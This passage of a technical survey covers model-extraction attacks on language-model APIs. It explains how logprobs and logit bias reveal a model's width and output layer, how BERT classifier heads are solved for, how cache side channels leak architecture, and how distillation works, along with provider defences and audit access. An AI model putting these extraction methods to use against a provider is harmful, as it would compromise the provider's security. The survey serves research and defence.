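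One exception is an ellipsoid centred on the origin, as in RMSNorm models without biases. Reversing the sign of every centred logit then gives another point on the same ellipsoid. The reversed output ranks the model's least likely token first, so it would rarely be a plausible forgery, but it shows that passing the check does not by itself prove that a model produced the output.

Finlayson and colleagues tested the ellipsoid as a signature on outputs from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. They first adjusted each model's outputs to fit the other models' subspaces, as a forger could. Then they reversed each model's last layer and checked whether the resulting vectors had length 1. The true source was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it.

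### The ellipsoid as a secret key

Finlayson and colleagues propose using the ellipsoid as a secret key to authenticate a model's outputs. In ordinary message authentication, a sender and a verifier share a secret key. The sender uses it to compute a short tag for each message, and the verifier recomputes the tag to check that the message is genuine. In the proposed scheme, the logprobs serve as both message and tag, and the verifier checks that they lie on the ellipsoid. The verifier needs the parameters of the last layer, but not the rest of the model or the prompt.

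For example, a law could require providers to deposit their ellipsoids with a third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could check the logprobs against the ellipsoid. The third party could also use the ellipsoid to forge outputs, so both sides would have to trust it.

The protection is much weaker than that of a cryptographic key, because the work of fitting an ellipsoid grows as a power of the width, while the work of guessing a key doubles with every added bit. In his April 2026 lecture, Finlayson still listed an unforgeable model signature as an open problem.

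The scheme also requires the API to return logprobs. In 2025, according to Finlayson and colleagues, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider whose API returned them, and only for a handful of models and through workarounds. Anyone who wants to hide where an output came from can alter the logprobs slightly, which moves them off the ellipsoid.

The check applies to one token at a time, so a forger could collect genuine logprobs from many prompts and arrange them so that their most likely tokens spell out a sentence the model never wrote. The provider could defend against this by recording every output, but that might be too expensive.

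Another defence relies on how much logprobs reveal about the preceding text. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows that the logprobs of h tokens, measured relative to that of one additional token, determine the hidden vector up to a linear transformation. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct prompts from this information. A verifier could use such a model to check whether each set of logprobs fits the text that supposedly preceded it.

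## What providers changed, and how much the changes hide

The attack on OpenAI's models depended on combining a logit bias with logprobs. Providers have since restricted that combination, and many newer models return no logprobs at all. These limits block the published attacks or make them more expensive, but most of them also make the API less useful to honest customers.

### Changes since 2023

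OpenAI made the first relevant change in 2023, when it stopped accepting the logprobs and echo options together. Echo repeated the prompt in the answer, so combining the two had given customers logprobs for the prompt's own tokens. According to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI still allowed either option alone.

The second change came in 2024, after Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI about their attack. A logit bias could still influence which token the model chose, but it no longer affected the logprobs in the answer. The earlier seven-token model has logits 6, 4, 3, 2, 0, −1 and −3. Before the change, adding 10 to the four lowest logits brought those tokens into the top five. After it, the API would report the tokens with logits 6, 4, 3, 2 and 0 whatever the bias, which would hide the last two tokens in this model and nearly all the tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000.

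Neither research group gives an exact date for the change. The old behaviour was still in place when Finlayson and colleagues collected data between 1 and 19 February 2024, and Carlini and colleagues reported the change in the conference version of their paper later that year. They say Google also modified its API to prevent the attack or make it more expensive, but don't say when or how.

OpenAI's change did not rule out extraction, because an API that accepts a logit bias can reveal logits through text alone. Carlini and colleagues estimate that having logprobs as well as logit bias makes the attack ten times cheaper. At that ratio, finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 would have cost about $8,000 instead of $800. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that recovering the whole output subspace of a similar model, with a width of 4,096, would cost $512 with logprobs and $16,384 without. They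 thought OpenAI was relying on the higher cost for protection, but doubted that this would last, because the expensive step is needed only once per model and anyone could publish the result.

### What the APIs returned in late 2026

In late 2026, OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* still documented both options. Customers could request logprobs for up to 20 tokens at each position, up from five in January 2024, and set biases from −100 to 100. But according to the page, support differed between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

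The evidence on logprobs for those models comes mostly from users. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" and expects it from any model in the GPT-5 series. The thread's title suggests that GPT-5.2 once returned logprobs. In another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user writes that no reasoning model has offered them since o1-preview, and that gpt-5-chat, which doesn't reason, lacks them too. Reasoning models generally don't accept a logit bias either.

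As of early October 2026, OpenAI had scheduled its older models gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo to shut down on 23 October, but listed no shutdown date for gpt-4.1 or gpt-4o. The version of gpt-3.5-turbo that Finlayson and colleagues measured was also due to shut down on 23 October, and one of the two versions that Carlini and colleagues attacked was due to shut down on 28 September.

For other providers the evidence is second-hand. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, a study of how models leak their training data, compared what several APIs return:

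| API | Logprobs per position | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, models that support the options | Up to 20 | −100 to 100 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | None | No |
| Azure OpenAI (Microsoft) | 5 | Not listed |
| Google Gemini | 20 | Not listed |
| Anthropic Claude | None | Never offered, as of March 2024 |

The entry for Gemini conflicts with the 2025 paper by Finlayson and colleagues, who named OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that still returned logprobs. Google may have changed its API between the two papers, or the two groups may have counted differently. The comparison doesn't include xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek.

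### Removing or restricting the logit bias

The simplest defence is to remove the logit bias. All the attacks by Carlini and colleagues need it, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover a full set of logprobs without it. But developers would lose its ordinary uses and could no longer use it to steer a model in a way that imitates fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings might leak logits, and that hiding logits completely could be difficult in the long run, partly because customers want them.

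A milder version replaces logit bias with a block-list, so that customers can ban tokens but not adjust their scores. Carlini and colleagues expect this to stop their attack while preserving some of the uses of logit bias. Customers could still keep a word out of a text, but to force a yes-or-no answer they would have to ban every other token instead of boosting "yes" and "no".

A provider could also keep both options but refuse any query that uses them together, as OpenAI did with echo and logprobs. This affects only customers who need both at once. Attackers can still use slower methods that rely on text alone, so extraction becomes more expensive but remains possible. OpenAI's 2024 change works similarly, except that a customer can still send both options in one query.

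Rate limits are harder to get right. To find a width of h, an attacker needs more than h logits for each prompt, and each answer with five logprobs reveals at most five. If the provider allows only 200 biased queries per prompt, the attacker gets at most 1,000 logits, too few to measure any width of 1,000 or more. The attacker could still measure a narrower model, because the rank of its answers would stop rising before the limit, although Carlini and colleagues describe such a limit as hiding widths up to the chosen number. The provider also can't set the limit just below the true width, because the limit would then reveal it.

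The service would also have to record how often customers had sent each prompt. It would have to count all customers' queries together, so that an attacker couldn't evade the limit by using many accounts. Carlini and colleagues consider this a significant privacy risk. For example, a customer who hits the limit on the first try could infer that other people had sent the same prompt.

### Adding noise or changing the model

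Adding enough noise to the logits can prevent the attack, but it also makes the model less useful. Carlini and colleagues ran preliminary experiments on ada, babbage and GPT-2, using noise with standard deviations from 0.0001 to 1. In Khilar's toy model, noise made the recovered W less accurate but did not hide the width, even when the noise was as large as the logits.

That much noise would noticeably damage the model's answers. Suppose a model's three tokens have logits of 1, 2 and 3, and the provider adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each. The second token then scores higher than the third about 24% of the time. If larger models behave like Khilar's, moderate noise could obscure W, but enough noise to hide the width would ruin the answers.

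Another approach is to change the model so that its outputs no longer lie in an h-dimensional subspace. Carlini and colleagues suggest splitting the last layer in two, with a non-linear function in between. The first part would expand the hidden vector from h numbers to t, where t is larger than the vocabulary size v, and the second would produce the v logits. They didn't build such a model, and they note that it would be inefficient. The second part alone would have t × v weights, which is more than v². That is over a billion weights for LLaMA 7B's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, compared with 131 million in the existing layer, and over 10 billion for a vocabulary of 100,000.

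Finlayson and colleagues point instead to existing designs without the bottleneck, such as models that read and write bytes. A byte has only 256 possible values, so the vocabulary is smaller than the model's width and the outputs can fill the whole space. Their rank then reveals only the vocabulary size, which is not secret. Such a design would fully prevent the attack and avoid some problems that large vocabularies cause, but the provider would have to train a new model.

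A provider can also make a trained model appear wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues did this with GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768. They extended W to 1,024 columns by adding columns perpendicular to the existing ones. Each time the model runs, it appends one random number to the hidden vector for each extra column, then multiplies by W. Every answer therefore contains a small random component outside the original subspace, and over many answers these components add 256 dimensions.

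The extra columns must be small enough not to affect the model's predictions noticeably, but large enough for their singular values to look genuine. In the test, the singular values made the model look 1,024 wide. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the decoy adds about 12.9 million numbers to a model of 124 million. This is the least disruptive of the defences because customers keep every option. However, it only misleads attackers about the width and doesn't stop them from collecting logits.

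Of these proposals, only the noise and the false width have experimental support; the others are supported only by argument. This is common in the field. In a review of 120 studies of hosted language models, Zhou and colleagues found that researchers tested defences on production services less than half as often as they tested attacks.

### What the top K scores leave open

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, study how much a single prompt reveals about the remaining scores when customers see only the K highest and can't influence which tokens those are. They consider every probability distribution consistent with the API's answer, which they call the identified set, and ask how far apart two of its members can be. They measure the gap by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute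 differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common.

Suppose a model has four tokens, A to D, and its API returns only the two highest scores as raw logits, 1.79 for A and 1.10 for B. Raising e to these powers gives about 6 and 3. The same calculation for C or D could give anything from almost 0 to 3, since neither can score higher than B.

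If C and D are both at 0, the probabilities of the four tokens are (0.667, 0.333, 0, 0). If both are at 3, the total is 15 and the probabilities are (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The distance between these two extremes is 0.4, and Nie and colleagues prove that no other pair is further apart. In general, if τ is the lowest score shown and Z is the sum of e raised to each score shown, the greatest distance is

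U = (v − K)e^τ / (Z + (v − K)e^τ).

In the example, v is 4, K is 2, e^τ is 3 and Z is 9, so U = 6/15 = 0.4.

If the API instead returns logprobs, as commercial APIs usually do, the customer sees −0.51 and −1.20, which correspond to probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. The ratio is still 2:1, but the customer now also knows that C and D share exactly 0.1, though not how they split it. The extremes are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0) and (0.6, 0.3, 0, 0.1), which are 0.1 apart. Because logprobs are already normalised, the uncertainty shrinks to the hidden tail, the total probability of the tokens not shown.

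The greatest distance can be smaller than the hidden tail. If A and B had probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25, the tail would be 0.4, but neither C nor D could exceed 0.25, so each would have to be at least 0.15. The greatest distance would again be 0.1. With four tokens and K = 2, the distance equals the tail only if the tail is no larger than the second-highest probability. A real vocabulary has so many hidden tokens that this limit makes no difference.

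Nie and colleagues calculated both figures for a small Qwen3 model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, which they had trained further on mathematics problems. When the API returned raw scores, U averaged 0.908 at K = 20, because each of the more than 150,000 hidden tokens could in principle have been as likely as the twentieth. At K = 100 it was still 0.809. With logprobs, which an API like OpenAI's returns, the figure at K = 20 was only 0.176.

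The result limits what anyone can learn from one answer on its own. The output-layer attack combined thousands of answers to different prompts, which all depend on the same W, and the theorem doesn't use that connection. The theorem also has little bearing on functional copying. The mathematics training had raised the model's score on a standard test from 4.0% to 44.6%. When Nie and colleagues trained copies on the same kind of problems, a copy that learned from top-K scores gained 12% of that improvement, and one that learned from all the scores gained 56%. A copy that learned from the model's written solutions gained 96%, and hiding scores would hardly have affected it.

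### Detecting extraction from traffic

A provider could leave the API as it is and watch for suspicious customers. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) proposes judging queries in batches, since an attacker's individual queries often look ordinary. The detector converts each query into a vector that represents its meaning and compares a batch of 1,500 incoming queries with past queries from honest customers.

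The comparison uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. It adds the average similarity within the new batch to the average similarity within the old batch, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. If all three averages are 0.50, the result is 0. If the average between the batches drops to 0.45, the result is 0.10. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing batches from honest users with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks.

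Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack queries with ordinary ones:

| Share of attack queries in the batch | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The six older methods adapted for comparison raised false alarms on 7.3% to 16.8% of honest batches. But even at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, a service that handled a billion queries a day would get around 2,000 false alarms each day from about 667,000 batches.

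All the simulated attackers tried to make a functional copy, using medical questions, reading-comprehension questions or text from Wikipedia. The results don't show how well the detector would catch someone extracting an output matrix, who might send the same short prompt thousands of times with different biases. The detector uses only the text of the queries, so it would ignore the biases. Carlini and colleagues are also cautious about defences of this kind, because attackers have often defeated earlier ones.

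### A flaw or a useful feature

The two groups that found the leak disagree about whether providers should close it. Carlini and colleagues treat it as a security flaw. They worry that someone might extend the attack and want developers to consider how small design decisions affect the whole system's security.

Finlayson and colleagues prefer to see the leak as a feature, and see no need for providers to change their APIs. They argue that knowing a model's width doesn't help a competitor improve its own model, and that full logprobs only make existing threats, such as functional copying, more efficient. The leak also lets customers check whether a provider has changed its model without telling them or is serving someone else's.

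Such checks are scarce. Zhou and colleagues reviewed the cryptographic and hardware methods that protect customers against a provider, and found none that a customer could adopt without the provider's cooperation. The subspace test needed only the ordinary API, but its value depends on access to full logprobs. The harm Carlini and colleagues fear would require a way to extract deeper layers, which nobody has found.

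OpenAI and Google restricted access. A customer who suspects that GPT-5 has changed can no longer run the subspace test to check, because the API returns no logprobs to compare.

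## What still separates black-box from white-box access

The extractions described so far compare as follows:

| Target | What the API returned | Queries | What the attacker recovered | What stayed undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with d features | Exact values | d, or d + 1 with an intercept | Every parameter | Nothing |
| Logistic regression | Confidences | 41 on average | Every parameter | Nothing |
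| Logistic regression | Labels only | About 2,050 on average | Parameters up to scale | The scale |
| ReLU network with 100,480 weights | 64-bit outputs | 3.0 million | Every weight, to within about 10⁻⁹ | Order and scale of the neurons |
| OpenAI's ada | Five logprobs, with a logit bias | Fewer than 20 million | The width, and W up to a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix | That matrix and every earlier layer |
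| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Five logprobs, with a logit bias | Fewer than 40 million | The width | W (nobody tried to extract it) and every earlier layer |

In each case the attacker wrote the model's answers as linear equations. A linear model's answers already have that form, and a logistic regression's confidences can be put in that form by taking a logarithm. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and the change in slope between two pieces gives the weights of one neuron. In a language model only the last step is linear, and the attack recovers parameters only from that step.

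The attack on ada left a matrix unknown because the hidden vectors are secret too. An attacker who could calculate them could solve for the weights as in an ordinary linear model.

### A private layer on a public encoder

Many companies download a public encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, and train one private layer on top of it. In *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) attacked classifiers built this way on BERT, an encoder released by Google whose standard version outputs 768 numbers per text.

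The attacker sends a sentence to the API and runs the same sentence through their own copy of BERT. If the classifier has two classes, the difference between the two logprobs is a·x + b, where x is BERT's list of 768 numbers for the sentence, a is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, and b is the difference between their intercepts. There are 769 unknowns, so 769 sentences are enough if their equations are independent. As with logistic regression, more classes don't require more queries, and the part of the weights that all classes share can't be recovered.

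Solving the equations requires only that the inputs be known and independent, and ordinary sentences meet both conditions. The attacker doesn't need to write a sentence that produces a chosen list of 768 numbers, which nobody knows how to do. The core of the attack took 20 lines of code.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested it on two tasks. In SST-2, the model classifies a sentence as positive or negative. In MNLI, it classifies the relation between two sentences as one of three types. "Agreement" is how often the copy and the original gave the same answer.

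| Task and encoder | Developer trained | Queries | Accuracy of the original | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT-base | Last layer only | 769 | 75% | 100% |
| SST-2, BERT-small | Last layer only | 513 | 70% | 100% |
| MNLI, BERT-base | Last layer only | 1,536 | 43% | 100% |
| MNLI, BERT-small | Last layer only | 1,024 | 45% | 100% |
| SST-2, BERT-base | Encoder too | 1,821 | 91% | 83% |
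| SST-2, BERT-small | Encoder too | 1,821 | 87% | 79% |
| MNLI, BERT-base | Encoder too | 3,456 | 83% | 44% |
| MNLI, BERT-small | Encoder too | 3,584 | 77% | 44% |

(The paper prints the query counts in the third and fourth rows the other way round, but it describes both as twice the encoder's width, which is 768 for BERT-base and 512 for BERT-small.)

The attack was perfect only against models whose encoder was left unchanged, and few developers would want to sell models that inaccurate. On MNLI, the original model was right 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Training the encoder as well made the originals much better but the attack much worse, because the attacker then had only an approximation of x. Even so, the attack on SST-2 needed only 1,821 queries. An older method, which trains a copy on the original's answers, reached about ten points more agreement but used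 67,349 queries.

Ordinary queries also worked better than strange ones. With 1,536 queries against the fine-tuned BERT-base classifier for SST-2, real sentences from the task produced a copy that agreed with the original on 81% of task inputs, compared with 63% for nonsense strings. A provider who watches for odd-looking traffic would therefore miss the more effective version of the attack.

*Gecko* (2026) makes an image encoder public and keeps a one-layer head private. In its security test, attackers sent 6,400 images to a classifier with 95.5% accuracy and trained copies on the returned probabilities. The copy that started from the public network and adjusted all of it reached 85.7%. The copy that kept the exact public encoder fixed did worst, at 55.8%. This does not contradict the results above, because these attackers trained their copies instead of solving for the head. If the head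 is a linear layer followed by softmax, an attacker with the exact encoder can write down the same equations as for BERT, but the test did not measure how well solving them would work.

### Learning a language model's outputs in polynomial time

When the encoder is secret, an attacker might still hope to reproduce everything the model outputs without finding its weights. Golowich, Liu and Shetty studied this in two 2025 papers, starting from a larger version of the logit matrix.

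Each row of the matrix corresponds to a prompt p, and each column to a pair consisting of a continuation f and a possible next token z. The entry is the centred logit of z (its logprob minus the average logprob over all tokens) given p followed by f.

A model has logit rank r if every matrix built this way, from any set of prompts and continuations, has rank at most r. Suppose the vocabulary has only the tokens "yes" and "no". Their centred logits are opposites, so it is enough to list the one for "yes":

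| Prompt | No continuation | Continuation 1 | Continuation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Row C is the average of rows A and B. If that holds for every continuation, anyone can compute how the model would continue C by querying it only on A and B.

The output layer alone keeps the rank at h or below only when there is no continuation. Each continuation adds a block of columns with rank at most h, but the relationships between prompts could differ from block to block, so k continuations could have a combined rank as high as k × h.

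In practice the relationships largely carry over. Golowich and colleagues built matrices from up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations, keeping 50 tokens for each continuation because the full matrix would not fit in storage. For the open model OLMo-7B, the i-th singular value fell roughly in proportion to 1/i^0.536. When the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed rank gives a fixed relative error however large the matrix becomes, whereas below 0.5 the required rank grows with the matrix. A smaller OLMo model had an exponent of 0.374 before training and acquired the structure early in training.

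The researchers' method continues one prompt by querying only unrelated ones, but they first had to query the target prompt itself to find the right combination. They expect that a different model could supply this combination, but left that to future work.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) gives a learning algorithm based on the observation. The learner can send any text and receives the logprob of every possible next token. Text samples alone would not be enough in general, because even a model of logit rank 2 can encode a noisy parity problem, which researchers widely believe has no fast solution. In this problem, the learner must find a secret subset of bits from examples labeled, with occasional errors, by whether the subset's sum is odd.

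The algorithm stores a set of basis prompts for each position in the text. To generate a token, it represents the text so far as a combination of basis prompts, combines their logprobs using the same weights, and samples from the result. It then computes the combination for the text with the new token added. This process can fail in two ways.

The first problem is that a row of the matrix has one entry for every possible continuation, which is far too many to compute, so the algorithm compares rows on a short list of test continuations. It then checks its predictions against the real model on new continuations. When a prediction fails, it adds that continuation to the list and starts again. Each failure reveals a direction that the earlier tests missed. Since there are only r directions, this happens roughly r times per position, up to logarithmic factors.

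The second problem is that the coefficients of the combination can grow by a large factor with every token, and errors grow with them. The algorithm avoids this by recalculating the coefficients for all positions together at each step, keeping each one at or below 2 in absolute value. This means solving a linear program, for which fast solvers exist.

The algorithm's running time and number of queries are polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size and the text length. The researchers ran a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the learned model produced readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

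The guarantee rests on an assumption that doesn't match measurements of real models. It assumes that the error of a rank-r approximation falls like 1/r^C for a sufficiently large constant C. On an OLMo model with a billion parameters, the error fell like 1/r^0.1, so halving it would take a rank about 1,000 times higher. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. The algorithm also needs logprobs for the whole vocabulary, which commercial APIs don't return.

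Even a perfect run would recover none of the original's parameters. A model with exact logit rank r is equivalent to a machine that keeps a list of r numbers and multiplies it by a different r × r matrix for each token it reads. With a rank of 4,000 and a vocabulary of 50,000, imitating a network of 8 million parameters would take matrices containing 800 billion numbers for every position in the text. The imitation would match the original's every output, but its internals would be unrelated, so nobody could use it to find out how many layers the original has or which of its weights make it refuse a request.

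### Timing and shared hardware

Details such as the number of layers can also leak through running time and memory use. Both depend on the arithmetic the computer performs, so an attacker who can observe either learns something about the model without solving any equations.

*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020) studies an attacker whose program shares a processor with the target network, as can happen on a rented cloud server. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and standard software does this in blocks whose number depends on the sizes of the matrices. The attacker's program monitors the cache, a small, fast memory that both programs use, to detect when the multiplication routines run. The attacker can then count the blocks and infer each layer's dimensions. For the image network VGG-16, this reduced the number of possible designs from more than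 5 trillion to 16.

The attack revealed the architecture but none of the weights. Knowing the architecture is still useful, since most attacks on ReLU networks assume that the attacker already has it.

Language model services also share hardware between customers. Zhou and colleagues describe how these services process several customers' requests in one batch and reuse stored computations when two prompts begin the same way. The attacks they cite exploit this sharing to learn about other customers, not about the model. Attackers have inferred other people's prompts from response times and the model's answers from the sizes of encrypted network packets. Models on phones and other local devices are more exposed because an attacker can have physical access to the hardware. Zhao and colleagues cite a fingerprinting method that identifies architectural details of language models on such devices.

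### Copying the behaviour instead

A competitor does not need a model's architecture or weights to build a comparable product. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used its Claude models to train their own, a method known as distillation. It said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, treated these claims as accusations and placed them in a long dispute over what counts as fraud and what is normal industry practice. Anthropic itself calls distillation widely used and legitimate when a company applies it to its own models.

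That is about as many queries as Carlini and colleagues allowed for extracting the last layer of ada. The same number of written answers from a leading model would give a rival a large training set.

Narrower models can be cheap to copy. *Thieves of Sesame Street* reports copying text classifiers and question-answering systems built on BERT for less than $400 in queries. The attackers had none of the original training data, and random sequences of words worked as queries.

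A copy also gains more skill from training on written answers than on exact scores. In the mathematics experiment by Nie and colleagues, the copy trained on complete scores gained little more than half of the original's added skill, even though it closed 99% of the gap to the original on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. On programming tasks, copies trained on scores gained 44% to 46% of the added skill, while a copy trained on written answers matched the original. One likely reason is that a written solution contains the model's own sequence of steps, while scores on somebody else's text show only how the model would have continued at each point.

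Solving equations can slightly improve on copying alone. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues combined the two methods for classifiers whose developers had also trained the encoder. They trained a copy on the original's answers, then discarded the copy's last layer and solved for a new one, using the copy's encoder to calculate x. Solving reused the same answers, so it took no extra queries. They tested this on three tasks with six encoders each. With budgets of about 6,700 to 39,000 queries, accuracy improved in 16 of the 18 cases, by at most 3 percentage points. (The paper reports 17, but one of those is a tie at the precision printed.) With budgets of 1,024 or 1,536 queries, the combination usually did worse than copying alone, probably because the copied encoder was still too inaccurate.

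A defence against copying has to work on the text itself, since the text is what customers pay for. Most defences make the answers worse or look for accounts that behave strangely, and an attacker can avoid detection by using many accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the random numbers that a model uses to choose its words. Each account receives answers with exactly the usual randomness. But when two accounts ask similar questions, the server uses the same random numbers for both, so the second account's answer repeats much of the first's.

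In the simplest version of the scheme, 50 accounts with 1,000 queries each collect 1,000 different answers instead of 50,000. The theoretical bound on the copy's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of different answers, so here it would be about seven times larger. In tests, copies trained on answers collected under the scheme did worse at mathematics and programming. The scheme links only similar questions, so its benefit depends on how varied the questions are.

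Copying currently harms a developer of language models more than extraction of the output matrix does. The matrix is a small part of a large model, and nobody has shown that it helps anyone build a competing one, whereas a copy can be sold as soon as it is finished. This judgement depends on how good copies of leading models are, and the public evidence on that is limited because the controlled results come from small models and the large-scale account comes from a company with an interest in the matter. A copy also doesn't reveal how the original works or how the company trained it, and it can fail where the original succeeds. Theft of the complete weights would be worse than either, since the thief would have the original model.

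### What only white-box access gives

Someone with the weights can see the activations, compute gradients and change the model. A black-box user can approximate some of this, but it takes many queries. For a small network that takes a 784-pixel image, estimating one gradient by changing each pixel slightly takes 785 queries, while software with access to the weights computes it in about the time it takes to run the network a few times. This method doesn't work on language models, because users can't change a prompt by tiny amounts. A black-box user also can't change a weight and observe the effect.

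Activations can correct a mistaken conclusion drawn from API queries, as they did when Carlini and colleagues underestimated the width of GPT-2 Small. They also come close to revealing the weights. If an API returned every intermediate value, each matrix in the model would be a linear model with known inputs and outputs, and an attacker could solve for each one separately, as with the private layer on BERT. Solving for a matrix with n columns takes n linearly independent inputs. The largest n in LLaMA 7B is 11,008, and each token of a prompt supplies one input to every matrix, so a few long prompts could in principle determine every matrix in the blocks, limited only by rounding. Keeping a model behind an API secret therefore depends on hiding the intermediate values as much as the weights.

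This creates a difficulty for audits, in which outsiders check a model for dangerous or unfair behaviour. The access that helps an auditor most is also the access that gives away the most:

| Access | What an auditor gains | What it reveals about the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Examples of what the model will write | Very little, unless the API accepts a logit bias |
| Logprobs for all tokens | Probabilities of rare answers | The width, and W up to an unknown matrix |
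| Hidden vectors before the last layer | Evidence of information the model doesn't express | W itself |
| All activations | A view of each step of the computation | In principle, nearly everything |
| Weights | Gradients, and the freedom to modify the model | Everything |

Logprobs alone can save an auditor a great deal of work. Suppose a dangerous ten-token answer has a probability of 0.25 at each token. An auditor who sees only text would need about a million samples to expect to see it once, while an auditor with logprobs can calculate the answer's log probability by adding those of its ten tokens.

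Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. With white-box access, auditors can search for failures with gradients, study how the model reaches its answers, and fine-tune it to see whether a suppressed ability returns. They also want auditors to have information about training and deployment that the weights don't contain.

One argument for relying on an API is that many audits concern only a model's outputs. To find out whether a lender's model treats two groups differently, an auditor can submit matched applications and compare the decisions. If an auditor gets a chatbot to write instructions for a weapon, that finding is valid regardless of the model's weights. Using an API also avoids creating another copy of the weights that someone could steal.

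Black-box and white-box access differ most in what a clean test result means. API access can be enough to show that a model can produce harmful answers, since one example proves it, but a claim that the model is safe needs more, because even a million harmless answers don't rule out a harmful one. The network that outputs zero except in one tiny region would pass almost any black-box test. White-box access gives a better chance of finding such a region but doesn't guarantee it, because an evaluator can have billions of weights without understanding what they compute.

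Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards to give auditors deeper access without leaking the weights. An API that returned activations would be a poor safeguard, because it takes so few prompts to solve for the matrices. It would be safer to let an auditor's program run on the provider's servers and release only its findings.

An auditor who has studied a model's weights can't verify from the weights alone that the provider is serving only that model. Zhou and colleagues call this requirement service integrity. For every request, the distribution of answers must be close to that of the promised model, and the bill must match the published price. The subspace test could help an auditor check the first condition, but only if the API returns logprobs.
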